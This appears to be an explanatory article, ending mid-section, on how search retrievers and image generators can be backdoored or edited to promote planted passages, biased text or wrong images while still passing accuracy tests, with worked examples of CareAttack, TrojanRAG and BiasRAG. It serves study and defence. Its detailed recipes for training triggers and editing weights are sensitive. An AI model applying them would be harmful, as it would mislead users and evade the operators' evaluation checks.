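# Tampered models that skew search rankings and generated images while passing accuracy tests

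## How a search model or image generator can be tampered with and still score well

Search engines, question-answering tools and image generators often run on models that their operators did not train. A developer downloads a checkpoint, a saved set of model weights (the numbers set by training), from a public site such as Hugging Face and builds it into a product. A tampered model is one whose weights or parts someone has changed for their own purposes. A tampered search model might put one company's page first for a few dozen queries and rank everything else as before. A tampered image generator might follow prompts correctly unless they contain a particular character, in which case it draws something else. Both work normally on nearly all inputs, so both can pass the accuracy tests people use to choose models.

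### How a retriever ranks

Older search methods look for shared words. A retriever compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from texts. Training places the embeddings of texts that belong together close to each other. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, which such a model can match to a passage about a "villain". They split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. One encoder embedded all the passages in advance, as lists of 768 numbers, and a second encoder embedded each question as it arrived. They trained both encoders to place a question closer to the passage that answers it than to other passages.

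The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(q, p) = q·p / (|q||p|), which runs from 1 for embeddings that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The retriever ranks the passages by cosine similarity and returns the top k.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers rather than 768, and a user asks how to reset a router. The original model embeds the query as (0.8, 0.6). The collection holds four passages, and the system returns two of them (k = 2). Someone then alters the weights so that the model embeds this one query as (0.28, 0.96).

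| Passage | Embedding | Similarity, original model | Similarity, tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the maker's reset instructions | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| B: a guide to buying a router | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| C: an advertisement for a repair service | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| D: a soup recipe | (−1, 0) | −0.80 | −0.28 |

The original model returns A and B. The tampered model returns C, the advertisement, followed by A, even though the query and passages are unchanged. In a two-encoder design like that of Karpukhin and colleagues, the attacker could do this by changing only the question encoder, without altering the millions of stored passage embeddings.

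In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from passages that a retriever has found, so the retriever's ranking determines which evidence the model gets. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's support address. If passages containing the attacker's address fill the top places, the language model is likely to repeat that address. The user may see only the finished answer, without the links that a search results page would let them compare.

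Image search works on the same principle: a model embeds pictures and words in a common space. The standard model, CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that matching pairs get similar embeddings. Its score for an image and a text is the cosine similarity of their embeddings times a scaling factor. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) points out that developers use a single CLIP checkpoint for many tasks. One system uses only the image embeddings, to classify photographs. Another uses the combined score to find images for a query, reorder another system's list, or pick the best of several candidates. A change to one encoder therefore affects some of these tasks and not others.

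### How a prompt becomes an image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and repeatedly applies a neural network, the denoiser, to remove it step by step, with the prompt steering each step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator used in much of the research on tampering. Its denoiser, a type of network called a U-Net, learns to predict the known noise added to training images. The training loss is the squared difference between the real and predicted noise. To save computing, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the image (a "latent"), and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

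The words come in through the text encoder, which turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word. Layers inside the denoiser then apply cross-attention. Each location in the half-finished image supplies a vector Q (a "query", though no search is involved), and each piece of the prompt supplies a key K and a value V. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where d is the length of the vectors. In words: compare the location's vector with every key, turn the results into weights that add up to one, and mix the values in those proportions. If the prompt is "a boat on a lake", a location in the middle of the picture might put a weight of 0.7 on "boat", 0.2 on "lake" and 0.1 on the rest. The next denoising step then pushes that patch towards looking like part of a boat. This happens at several resolutions and at every step.

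The denoiser thus receives embeddings and never the words themselves. If the prompt is "a boat on a lake" but the denoiser receives the embeddings of "a portrait of a man", it will produce a good portrait. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser, but Stable Diffusion uses a ready-made one from CLIP, as Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) explain in *Rickrolling the Artist*. An attacker can therefore change the text encoder and leave the other parts alone. The text encoder is also smaller, with about 123 million parameters against some 860 million in the denoiser, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). An attacker could instead alter the denoiser itself or supply a LoRA adapter, a small add-on set of weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model.

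### Backdoors, and the scores people use

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early account of how a tampered model can pass a user's accuracy test. In its scenario, the user outsources training or downloads a trained model, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some threshold. The attacker therefore needs a model that meets the threshold on data the attacker has never seen, but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow sticky note on them. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

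To explain how one set of weights can do both jobs, Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that only checks for the sticky note and overrides the first when it finds one. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, but training on a mixture of ordinary and marked examples can build both functions into the weights of the first.

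A *backdoor* is a hidden rule in a model that changes its behaviour when a certain feature appears in the input. The *trigger* is that feature, which can be a word, phrase, character or topic. *Clean accuracy* is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the result the attacker wants.

That last definition is loose because each paper defines the attacker's aim differently. For a sign classifier, the aim is a wrong label, which one can count. Liu and colleagues use five chosen passages for each target query and report how many of them, on average, rank in the top five. Their retriever's trigger is a list of target queries rather than an odd character. Struppek and colleagues think a plain success rate suits image generators badly, since a picture can show only part of what the attacker wanted, so they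 measure how close the altered output comes to the target. A 95% success rate may therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

On the side of ordinary quality, three scores recur:

- Top-k accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the k returned passages contains the answer.
- CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings.
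- FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far a whole set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, by comparing the mean and spread of their embeddings, and lower is better.

CLIPScore can miss a backdoor in an image generator if the tester computes the score with the generator's own tampered text encoder. That encoder gives a triggered prompt the embedding of the attacker's target, so the attacker's picture counts as a good match. Struppek and colleagues used a clean copy of CLIP for their measurements instead.

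### Who can change a model, and what else an attacker might do

The simplest way to distribute a tampered model is to download a public retriever, edit it and upload the result to a model hub under a plausible name. Struppek and colleagues list look-alike web addresses and malicious code repositories as other routes, and note that many people deploy models by following an online tutorial line by line. They also observe that users of text encoders mostly run them unchanged, so the backdoor usually doesn't have to survive further training. It may survive anyway. When Gu and colleagues retrained a tampered classifier of US traffic signs to read Swedish ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

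An attacker who cannot get a tampered model chosen might still be able to substitute it for the one that was. Liu and colleagues mention compromising an update pipeline or swapping an open-source embedding model just before deployment. They do not list insiders, but an employee with permission to overwrite the stored weights could do the same, because the method needs little more than that permission.

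In their remaining case, the attacker is the service provider itself, such as a shopping platform that edits its own retriever to promote certain items. The provider runs the tests itself, so it has no acceptance test to pass and needs to hide the change only from customers, sellers and perhaps a regulator.

Changing a model is one of several ways to corrupt what a search tool or generator puts out. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on generative AI by what the attacker controls, and the distinctions carry over to search:

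- *The model.* The attacker changes weights or parts.
- *The documents.* The attacker puts planted passages into the searched collection, written so that an untouched retriever ranks them highly.
- *The training data.* The attacker slips examples into material on which somebody else will train, and the victim's own training run then produces the bad weights. The number of examples can be small: Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review, cite a finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.
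- *The input.* The attacker words a prompt, or perturbs an image, so that an unaltered model goes wrong.

In practice these kinds of tampering overlap. Gu and colleagues set the weights of their sign classifier by training it on poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues edit a retriever and also plant passages in the collection for it to find. They argue that editing the model is harder to detect than planting text, because filters can pick out the stilted wording of passages designed to rank highly. The argument has some merit, since passages can read like ordinary prose when the retriever has been edited to favor them. But the false claims are still in the collection, where somebody could read them.

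If a backdoor has an unusual trigger, someone also has to get it into the prompt. One such trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter. Struppek and colleagues imagine a malicious tool that inserts it while offering to improve users' prompts. If the trigger is a common word or topic, users type it themselves.

### Why the average barely moves

Suppose a retriever answers 80% of queries correctly. An attacker alters how it handles one query in 1,000, and it now gets all of those wrong. Accuracy falls only to 0.999 × 80% + 0.001 × 0% = 79.92%, even though the attack succeeds every time. In general, if an attack affects a share f of queries, average accuracy cannot fall by more than f. Here that limit is 0.1 percentage points, which the attack would reach only if the original model had answered every affected query correctly.

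A drop of 0.08 points is too small to notice. Karpukhin and colleagues used the test set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, which has 3,610 questions. The attack would spoil three or four of them, about three of which the model would otherwise have answered correctly. On a test of that size, the random choice of questions alone gives a standard error of roughly 0.67 points, about eight times the drop. Harmless training decisions also change the score more than the attack does. Karpukhin and colleagues got 78.4% top-20 accuracy on this set from a retriever trained on Natural Questions alone, and 79.4% when they trained it on several collections together. Comparing the two models query by query is a better check for a tester who has the original, but ordinary retraining also changes some answers, and three altered by the attack would not stand out among them.

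All this assumes that the test contains affected queries in the same proportion as real use, but often it contains none. Hardly any English test prompts contain a Cyrillic letter, so a backdoor triggered by one may not reduce clean accuracy.

A few wrong images also have little effect on FID. If ten images in a test set of 10,000 show the wrong thing, the mean embedding shifts by a thousandth of the difference between those images and the ones they replaced. FID also ignores prompts, so a sharp, realistic picture of the wrong subject barely worsens the score. When Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors into one text encoder, each replacing the whole content of a triggered prompt, the FID on clean prompts improved.

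A score can stay the same even on a query whose results the attacker has altered. In the router example, the tampered model returned the advertisement first and the correct instructions second. The correct answer is still in the top two, so top-2 accuracy counts the query as a success both before and after the tampering. The change would show up only in a measure based on the first result.

Testers can break the average down by topic. Suppose the affected queries make up one in 1,000 overall and all concern a topic that accounts for one query in 100. A tenth of the queries on that topic now fail, so its accuracy drops from 80% to 72%, which is enough to notice. Fairness measures break results down in a similar way to compare how a system treats different groups, but they cover only the groups the tester chose beforehand.

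## Search models changed to promote chosen passages

An attacker can make a retriever rank chosen passages first by changing its weights in one of two ways. One is to train it on altered examples, so that it learns a backdoor along with its ordinary task. The other is to take a finished retriever, calculate which change to the weights would shift the chosen queries, and apply it. Researchers used the training method to attack code search as early as 2022. Direct editing is more recent, and Liu and colleagues published their method, CareAttack, in June 2026.

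Most of these attacks also need planted passages, because a retriever can only return what the collection contains. This makes the results harder to interpret. If the attacker's text ranks at the top, the altered model may be the cause, or the text may answer the question well enough that an unaltered retriever would also have ranked it highly.

### How training ties a trigger to a passage

Contrastive training is the usual way to build a retriever. Each example consists of a question q, a passage p⁺ that answers it, and some passages that do not (the negatives). The loss for the example is

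−log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, p)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity, the sum runs over the right passage and all the negatives, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. Take τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 for the right passage, and 0.6 for each of two negatives. The fraction comes to 0.79 and the loss to 0.24. If training pushes the negatives down to 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. Nothing in the formula concerns meaning as such. Any feature that the question shares with the right passage and not with the negatives will lower the loss, whether that feature is a topic or a grammatical mistake.

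Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used grammar errors to build a backdoor into a search model. In a fifth of the training pairs, they put errors into both the question and the passage that answers it. The passage still answered the question, so a check for wrong answers would have found none. They took 27 kinds of error from a corpus of student essays and used each in proportion to how often the students made it.

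To simplify what the retriever learns from such pairs, suppose the similarity of two texts is the sum of a topic score and an error score, and the error score is zero unless both texts contain errors. Training raises the error score, say to 0.7, because a higher one lifts the right passage above the grammatical negatives and so lowers the loss. The attacker then plants an off-topic advertisement full of errors. For a correctly written question, the advertisement scores 0.1 for topic and nothing for errors. For a question with errors, it scores 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and outranks the genuine answer, which is grammatical and scores 0.7 for topic alone.

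Long and colleagues planted 10,000 passages containing errors among the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues had used. The planted passages made up 0.048% of the collection. In one example, when a question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid contains two mistakes, the retriever returns an advertisement for a fringed skirt. They tested on five sets of questions, and the figures below are percentages of questions.

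| Question set | Right passage in top five, untouched retriever | Right passage in top five, tampered retriever | Planted passage in top five, correct questions | Planted passage in top five, questions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5 | 67.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| WebQuestions | 59.5 | 59.7 | 0.3 | 12.5 |
| CuratedTREC | 69.9 | 68.9 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| TriviaQA | 70.5 | 71.1 | 0.8 | 41.9 |
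| SQuAD | 33.5 | 34.1 | 1.5 | 52.2 |

The second and third columns are for correctly written questions, and they differ by about one point at most. The last column varies widely. The two lowest rates belong to the sets with the fewest training questions (about 2,400 for WebQuestions and 1,100 for CuratedTREC), but Natural Questions has 58,900 and its rate is only a little higher, so the amount of training can't fully explain the variation. The untouched retriever does worst on SQuAD, so the planted passages may face weaker competition there.

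Errors in a question can also lead an untampered retriever to return planted passages. When Long and colleagues tested a second model, Contriever, on questions with errors, the untampered version put a planted passage in the top five for 1.6% of them, and the tampered version did so for 8.9%. At least on that model, most of the effect therefore comes from the backdoor.

The choice of negatives affected the attack's success more than anything the attacker did. Negatives are often the right passages for the other questions in the same batch, which the model processes together. They can also be hard negatives, which are passages found by keyword search that resemble the question but do not answer it. On WebQuestions, the attack's top-five success rate was 3.5% when the model was trained with batch negatives alone. With hard negatives alone it was 59.9%, though planted passages then also appeared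 for 14.5% of correctly written questions.

The simplified picture explains the gap. If a fifth of the pairs contain errors, many of the batch negatives do too. A larger error part then raises their scores along with the right passage's score, so the loss barely falls. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text, so they don't keep the error part from growing. Long and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the altered passages from the batch negatives in a mixed design, and success rose from 10.3% to 50.1%. Their attacker only supplies data and doesn't control the victim's training, but an attacker who trains the retriever and publishes the checkpoint can choose negatives that suit the backdoor.

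Grammar errors are useful triggers because users make them unprompted. Long and colleagues had no figures for search queries but cite an estimate of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails. If mistakes are that common in queries, though, the backdoor will go off often, and users will see irrelevant passages, such as one about skirts in response to a question about Hagrid. Because the trigger is unrelated to the subject of the question, an attacker can use it to spread spam but not to choose which question gets which passage.

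### Several triggers, each with its own text

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, gave the attacker that choice. Their attacker publishes a retriever and its collection as a package advertised as a way to update a language model's knowledge. The attack leaves the language model unchanged, and the attacker needs to know nothing about it. The triggers can be rare strings of letters that the attacker types, or ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?" that users type without knowing they set off the attack.

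For each question containing a trigger, a language model writes passages supporting the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker then trains the search model with these passages as the correct results and unrelated texts from the collection as negatives. Cheng and colleagues also extract the main facts of each question as subject-relation-object triples and add them to the training data to tighten the match.

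Several backdoors in one retriever can interfere with each other. If two triggers pull questions towards the same region of the embedding space, a question with one of them may retrieve a mixture of both sets of passages, and the language model may then decline to answer. Cheng and colleagues divide the backdoors by type of question (who, where, when), aiming to keep training for one from disturbing another. They also direct all triggered questions of the same type to one answer, so every triggered "who" question leads to the same name. The retriever's total loss is the ordinary loss on clean questions plus one term for each backdoor.

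They report how often the language model's answer exactly matched the attacker's target. For Vicuna, an open language model, the rate on Natural Questions was 5% in a clean set-up, 90% with the attacker's own triggers and 89% with the everyday phrases. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the rate was 75% with the triggers and 61% with the phrases. Three other language models reached between 76.5% and 89.5% on Natural Questions. One of them, ChatGLM, already matched the target in 57% of cases in the clean set-up, so the attack explains only part of its 83.5% rate.

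These numbers do not make clear how much the backdoor contributed. A language model wrote the planted passages to fit the questions, so an untouched retriever might have found many of them anyway. Cheng and colleagues compare their attack with a clean set-up and with an attack through the prompt, but neither comparison isolates the effect of planting the passages.

### Ten planted snippets in a code search

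Programming assistants often look up existing code before they write new code. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if the retriever, the model that finds this code, has a backdoor. The attacker wants requests that contain a common word, such as "file", to bring up code with a known security flaw. If a programmer asked for a function that handles files, the assistant would then have an unsafe example to draw on.

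The backdoor links the chosen word in a request to an unusual variable or function name in the code. In training pairs whose request contains the word, the attacker adds the name to the matching code, so the retriever learns to associate the two. An earlier attack, BadCode, used the same link but inserted the name where it fitted the surrounding code. The retriever could still match those pairs by meaning, so training put little pressure on it to learn the shortcut. Li and colleagues instead put the name where it most distorts the code's embedding, which makes matching by meaning less reliable. For requests containing "file", this raised the share that returned a planted snippet in the top five results from 16% to 50%.

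They then planted ten snippets with real vulnerabilities in a collection of about 22,000 (less than 0.05%). They picked snippets that resembled typical code in the collection because these are the most likely to come up for many different requests. The attacker knew the collection in half of the tests and had to guess what it looked like from public code in the other half. The assistant received the ten highest-ranked snippets. All figures below are percentages.

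| Word in the request | Requests that contain it | Attacker knows the collection | Planted snippet in top five | Vulnerable code, GPT-4o | Vulnerable code, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | 7.8 | yes | 36.6 | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| given | 7.8 | no | 51.3 | 41.4 | 38.7 |
| file | 6.3 | yes | 50.0 | 39.3 | 42.2 |
| file | 6.3 | no | 39.4 | 29.5 | 24.4 |
| get | 8.0 | yes | 38.6 | 33.9 | 32.4 |
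| get | 8.0 | no | 42.1 | 29.5 | 32.9 |
| no attack | | | | 17.6 | 7.6 |

Li and colleagues attribute their headline result of 51.3% in the text to an attacker who knows the collection, but their results table lists it under an attacker who does not. For two of the three words, the attacker without that knowledge did better, which suggests that knowing the collection helps little. Planting more snippets helps a good deal. For "file", a single snippet reached the top five for 12% of requests, and 100 snippets, still only 0.45% of the collection, did so for 83%.

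The figures for vulnerable code need more caution. When Li and colleagues ran BadCode in the same system, a planted snippet reached the top ten for fewer than 5% of requests. Yet 18 to 23% of the code from DeepSeek-R1 counted as vulnerable, against 7.6% without an attack. Planted snippets that appeared so rarely cannot account for a rise of that size, so the 7.6% baseline looks too low. Comparing the stronger backdoor with BadCode is probably fairer, and gives an effect of 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on the word and the model.

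DeepSeek-R1, one of the two language models under test, also decided which code was vulnerable. In a sample of 100 snippets, it flagged 71% of those that two human reviewers considered vulnerable and 23% of those they considered safe. Because of these errors, the absolute rates of vulnerable code are only rough estimates.

On requests without the chosen word, the tampered retriever ranked the right code slightly higher on average than the untouched one did. That average excludes the 6 to 8% of requests on which the backdoor acts. This share is far larger than the one query in 1,000 in the earlier calculation, and a test of only these requests might well reveal the tampering.

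### A backdoor that works without planted text

These attackers all need to get their own text into the collection, which may be impossible if it consists of, say, a company's technical manuals. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) showed that a tampered retriever can do harm even when nobody has altered the collection.

The study examined agentic search, in which a language model (the agent) searches, reads the results, and decides whether to search again with a new query. The attacker cannot control these later queries. But in the system studied, the retriever receives the user's original question along with each new query, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever every time.

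The simplest of their backdoors pushes helpful passages down the search results when a question contains the trigger, so the agent works with irrelevant ones. During training, the attacker pairs questions that contain the trigger with passages that the original retriever scored among the lowest. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with two retrievers and three triggers, including the ordinary words "author" and "how". They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On questions without the trigger, the tampered retrievers changed F1 by at most 1.92 points. With the trigger, F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. For instance, one retriever's F1 on HotpotQA was 54.0 without the word "author" and 25.6 with it.

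One further backdoor keeps a single existing document in the results round after round, whatever the agent's query. Another promotes passages that tend to be insufficient for the agent's task, so the agent keeps searching and the operator pays for the extra rounds.

An attacker who changes only the retriever can make it bury a true statement or keep showing the same document, but the retriever cannot return a false support address unless someone plants that text in the collection.

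### Editing the weights directly

An attacker needs thousands of examples and a full training run to train a backdoor. CareAttack requires only a list of target queries and, for each query, the passages to promote and the rival passages that the original retriever ranks highly.

Liu and colleagues state the aim as a loss over pairs of passages. For a target query p, a passage m to promote and a rival b, the loss is

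max(0, δ − s(p, m) + s(p, b)),

where δ is a margin. If the margin is 0.1, the target passage has a similarity of 0.60 and the rival has 0.80, the loss is 0.30. It reaches zero when the target passage leads by 0.1, and lifting the passage any further brings no gain. Passages far below the top five receive extra weight, because the language model will read only the top five.

The attack edits a few of the retriever's last layers. Each layer contains a matrix W that multiplies an internal vector k, called the key, and the product Wk feeds into the representation of the text. Liu and colleagues run each target query through the retriever and record its key. They also calculate r, the change in the output that would help the attack, by blending the direction in which the loss falls fastest with the direction from the rivals' average embedding to that of the target passages. The matrix ΔW that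 they add to W should satisfy ΔW k = r for all the target queries at once.

With many target queries there may be no such matrix, or only one with very large entries that would upset everything else. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the ΔW that minimises

Σ |ΔW kᵢ − rᵢ|² + λ |ΔW|².

This is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the rows of K are the keys and the rows of R are the desired changes, the solution is

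ΔW = Rᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹K,

which a computer can work out directly, without training step by step. For a single target query it reduces to ΔW = r kᵀ / (|k|² + λ). An arbitrary query with internal vector x then sees its output change by

r · (k·x) / (|k|² + λ).

Every query therefore moves in the direction r, and how far it moves depends on how much its own vector overlaps with the key.

As a two-dimensional example, let the key be k = (1, 0), the desired change r = (0, 1), and λ = 0. For simplicity, suppose the layer originally passed vectors through unchanged and its output is the final embedding.

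| Query | Vector before the edit | Overlap with the key | Change | Vector after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target query | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Query in between | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 0.6) | (0.6, 1.4) |
| Query at right angles | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Suppose a rival passage is at (0.96, 0.28) and the attacker's passage is at (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, the target query has a similarity of 0.96 to the rival and 0.60 to the attacker's passage. After the edit, the similarities are 0.88 and 0.99, so the attacker's passage ranks first. The query at right angles does not move. The query in between moves 60% of the way, although the attacker was not targeting it. Whether its results change depends on how close its leading passages were to one another. A larger λ shortens every move. With λ = 0.25, even the target query would move only 80% of the way.

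Real retrievers use vectors with far more entries, which leaves more room for queries to lie nearly at right angles to the keys. The example also omits the edit's effect on passages. The retrievers in this study embed queries and passages with the same weights, so the edit also shifts any passage whose vector overlaps with a key.

### Clashing edits, and the repair of other queries

Two target queries conflict when they have similar keys but need different changes. Suppose both keys are close to (1, 0), but one query needs a change of (0, 1) and the other needs (0, −1). The least-squares solution is the average of the two changes, which is zero, so the attack fails on both queries.

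CareAttack checks every pair of target queries for clashes and puts queries that clash in different groups. It then computes a separate least-squares solution for each group. Adding these solutions together could bring the clashes back, so where two of them point partly against each other, the method first removes the opposing part. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 1) have a dot product of −1. Removing the part of the first vector that opposes the second leaves (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to (−1, 1), so adding it no longer undoes any of the second change.

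Taking account of clashes between queries seems to have mattered little at the scale of these experiments. Liu and colleagues also tried MEMIT, an existing method for editing facts in language models, which solves for all the target queries at once and ignores clashes. On MS MARCO, a set of web queries, MEMIT brought an average of 4.86 of the five target passages into the top five with one retriever, compared with 4.84 for the full CareAttack. With the other retriever, MEMIT averaged 4.80 and CareAttack 4.89. On Natural Questions, assigning queries to groups at random gave an average of 4.93, compared with 5.00 for groups that took account of clashes. With 100 queries and five passages for each, these gaps amount to between two and nine passages out of 500. The extra weight for low-ranked passages made more difference, as removing it lowered the average on Natural Questions from 5.00 to 4.79.

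The last step corrects queries like the one in between, which the edit moved by accident. The attacker collects ordinary queries and records how the original retriever scored the candidate passages for each. This requires access to the original retriever but not to its training data. A short training run then adjusts only the edited matrices until the scores for the ordinary queries again follow the old pattern. A second term in the loss keeps each target passage above its strongest rival, so that the repair does not undo the attack, and a third keeps the weights near their edited values. On Natural Questions, the repair brought results for the other queries close to the original ones. The attacker lost seven of the 500 target passages, which lowered the average from 5.00 to 4.93.

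### How far the edit lifts the passages

Liu and colleagues ran the attack on two popular open retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3, with 100 target queries from each of three datasets. They planted five passages per query in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. In MS MARCO, the largest, the 500 planted passages were less than 0.006% of the collection. The table shows the average number of a query's five planted passages that reached the top five.

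| Retriever | Method | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | planting only | 4.72 | 1.87 | 2.65 |
| | planting with optimised text | 4.97 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| | LoRA training | 4.95 | 4.41 | 4.66 |
| | CareAttack | 5.00 | 4.84 | 4.93 |
| BGE-M3 | planting only | 4.87 | 2.41 | 3.18 |
| | planting with optimised text | 5.00 | 4.68 | 4.84 |
| | LoRA training | 4.99 | 3.81 | 4.85 |
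| | CareAttack | 4.99 | 4.89 | 4.90 |

"Planting with optimised text" refers to PoisonedRAG, an attack that leaves the retriever unchanged and adds material to the planted passages to make them rank higher. The figures are for the version in which the attacker can see the retriever's weights. PoisonedRAG achieves most of CareAttack's effect on rankings, and nearly matches it with BGE-M3, so an attacker who can plant passages improves their ranking only modestly by also editing the model. The other advantage of editing the model is that the planted text stays readable, whereas PoisonedRAG's passages begin with fragments of program code and stray foreign characters.

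CareAttack altered 9.4 million of the 596 million weights in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, or 1.58%, while training with a LoRA adapter affected 14.78%. The small share helps to explain why the attack needs little computation. The calculation took about 36 minutes on a single graphics processor for 100 target queries and about 44 minutes for 300. The share does not measure how much the model's behaviour changed, because the altered matrices are near the end of the network and affect every embedding to some degree.

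### What planting does alone, and what editing adds

Liu and colleagues also passed the top five passages to two language models and examined the answers in three set-ups: with the clean collection, after planting, and after both planting and editing. This comparison, which the work on TrojanRAG lacks, lets readers distinguish the effect of planting from that of editing. The figures, for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, are the percentages of answers that contained what the attacker wanted.

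| Dataset | Language model | Clean collection | After planting | After planting and editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | LLaMA-7B | 6 | 76 | 81 |
| | Mistral-7B | 7 | 94 | 96 |
| MS MARCO | LLaMA-7B | 5 | 29 | 78 |
| | Mistral-7B | 3 | 47 | 93 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-7B | 4 | 62 | 86 |
| | Mistral-7B | 3 | 73 | 98 |

With Mistral-7B on MS MARCO, planting passages added 44 points and editing the retriever added another 46. The gains were 70 and 25 points on Natural Questions, and 87 and 2 on HotpotQA. The attacker hardly needed to edit the retriever on HotpotQA, because the unedited model already placed an average of 4.72 of the five planted passages in the top five.

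The likely reason is that planted passages face less competition in HotpotQA than in MS MARCO. A HotpotQA question combines several facts, and a passage that states an answer to the whole question probably resembles it more closely than any Wikipedia page does. MS MARCO consists of real web queries and nearly nine million web passages, many of which cover the same topic as the query. One of the target queries asks whether an IRA, an American retirement account, is the same as a 403(b), another kind of retirement plan. Without the planted passages, the untouched retriever returned calculators and general pages about IRAs, and LLaMA-7B replied that it did not know. The edited retriever returned five passages that all claimed the two were the same, and LLaMA-7B repeated the claim.

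The edit also pushes honest passages out of the search results. On MS MARCO, when the attacker had planted passages but not yet edited the search model, Mistral-7B still gave the correct answer in 40% of its responses, because it still received some honest passages. After the edit, that fell to 1%. The attacker had five passages to fill the five places in the results, so a successful edit left no room for others. A system that reads twenty passages would still receive some honest ones unless the attacker planted more.

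The percentages count only responses that contain the attacker's exact answer. In the retirement account example, that answer was "yes", so the model's response, "ira is same as 403b", would not be counted even though it agrees. Such misses would make the attack look weaker than it was. However, both language models are small and date from 2023. A more capable model might know that the two accounts differ and say so, even when given five passages claiming otherwise, but the experiments did not test one.

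Liu and colleagues also don't show how well the attack works when a user rephrases a question, because they measured promotion on the same 100 queries they had used to compute the edit. A rephrased question would have a somewhat different internal vector, which would move only part of the way, like the query in between. That might be enough to promote the planted passages where they already rank just below the top five, as they might on HotpotQA, but too little where many good passages rank above them.

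## A search model changed to serve biased text about one group

CareAttack needs a list of target queries, but an attacker who wants to smear a whole group of people cannot list every question that might mention them. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) presents BiasRAG, an attack built for this case. It makes a RAG system write prejudiced text about one group when the question contains a trigger, and is meant to leave all other answers unchanged.

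The attacker first publishes a tampered query encoder on a model hub and watches the download counts. Once people appear to be using it, the attacker plants biased passages where those users' systems will collect them, for instance on websites that crawlers visit. In the main experiments, the target group is Jews, and the comparison groups are Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus. Other experiments target women, elderly people and African Americans.

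Little other work exists. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes only two aimed at fairness, BiasRAG and BRRA. BRRA depends on planted documents.

### Three objectives for one encoder

BiasRAG uses Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), the two-encoder design of Karpukhin and colleagues, and changes only the encoder for questions, as in the router example. The trigger is a short, meaningless string of letters, although an ordinary phrase could take its place. The attacker trains the encoder with three objectives:

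- If a question is about the target group and contains the trigger, move its embedding towards the embeddings of biased terms.
- If a question is about another group and contains the trigger, keep it close to the passage that answers it.
- If a question does not contain the trigger, keep it close to the passage that answers it and away from the biased terms.

Schematically, the total loss is

L(trigger, target group → biased terms) + λ₁ L(trigger, other group → right passage) + λ₂ L(no trigger → right passage).

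Each L is the contrastive loss described earlier, and the arrow points to the result that training treats as correct. In the first term, the passage that answers the question becomes one of the negatives. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1, so neither term that preserves normal behaviour can have a larger weight than the attack term.

The encoder must respond only when a question contains both the trigger and a mention of the target group. Suppose a biased passage has a similarity of 0.1 to any question, plus 0.3 if the question mentions the group and another 0.3 if it contains the trigger. If the right passage always scores 0.6, the biased passage outranks it only when both are present, with a score of 0.7.

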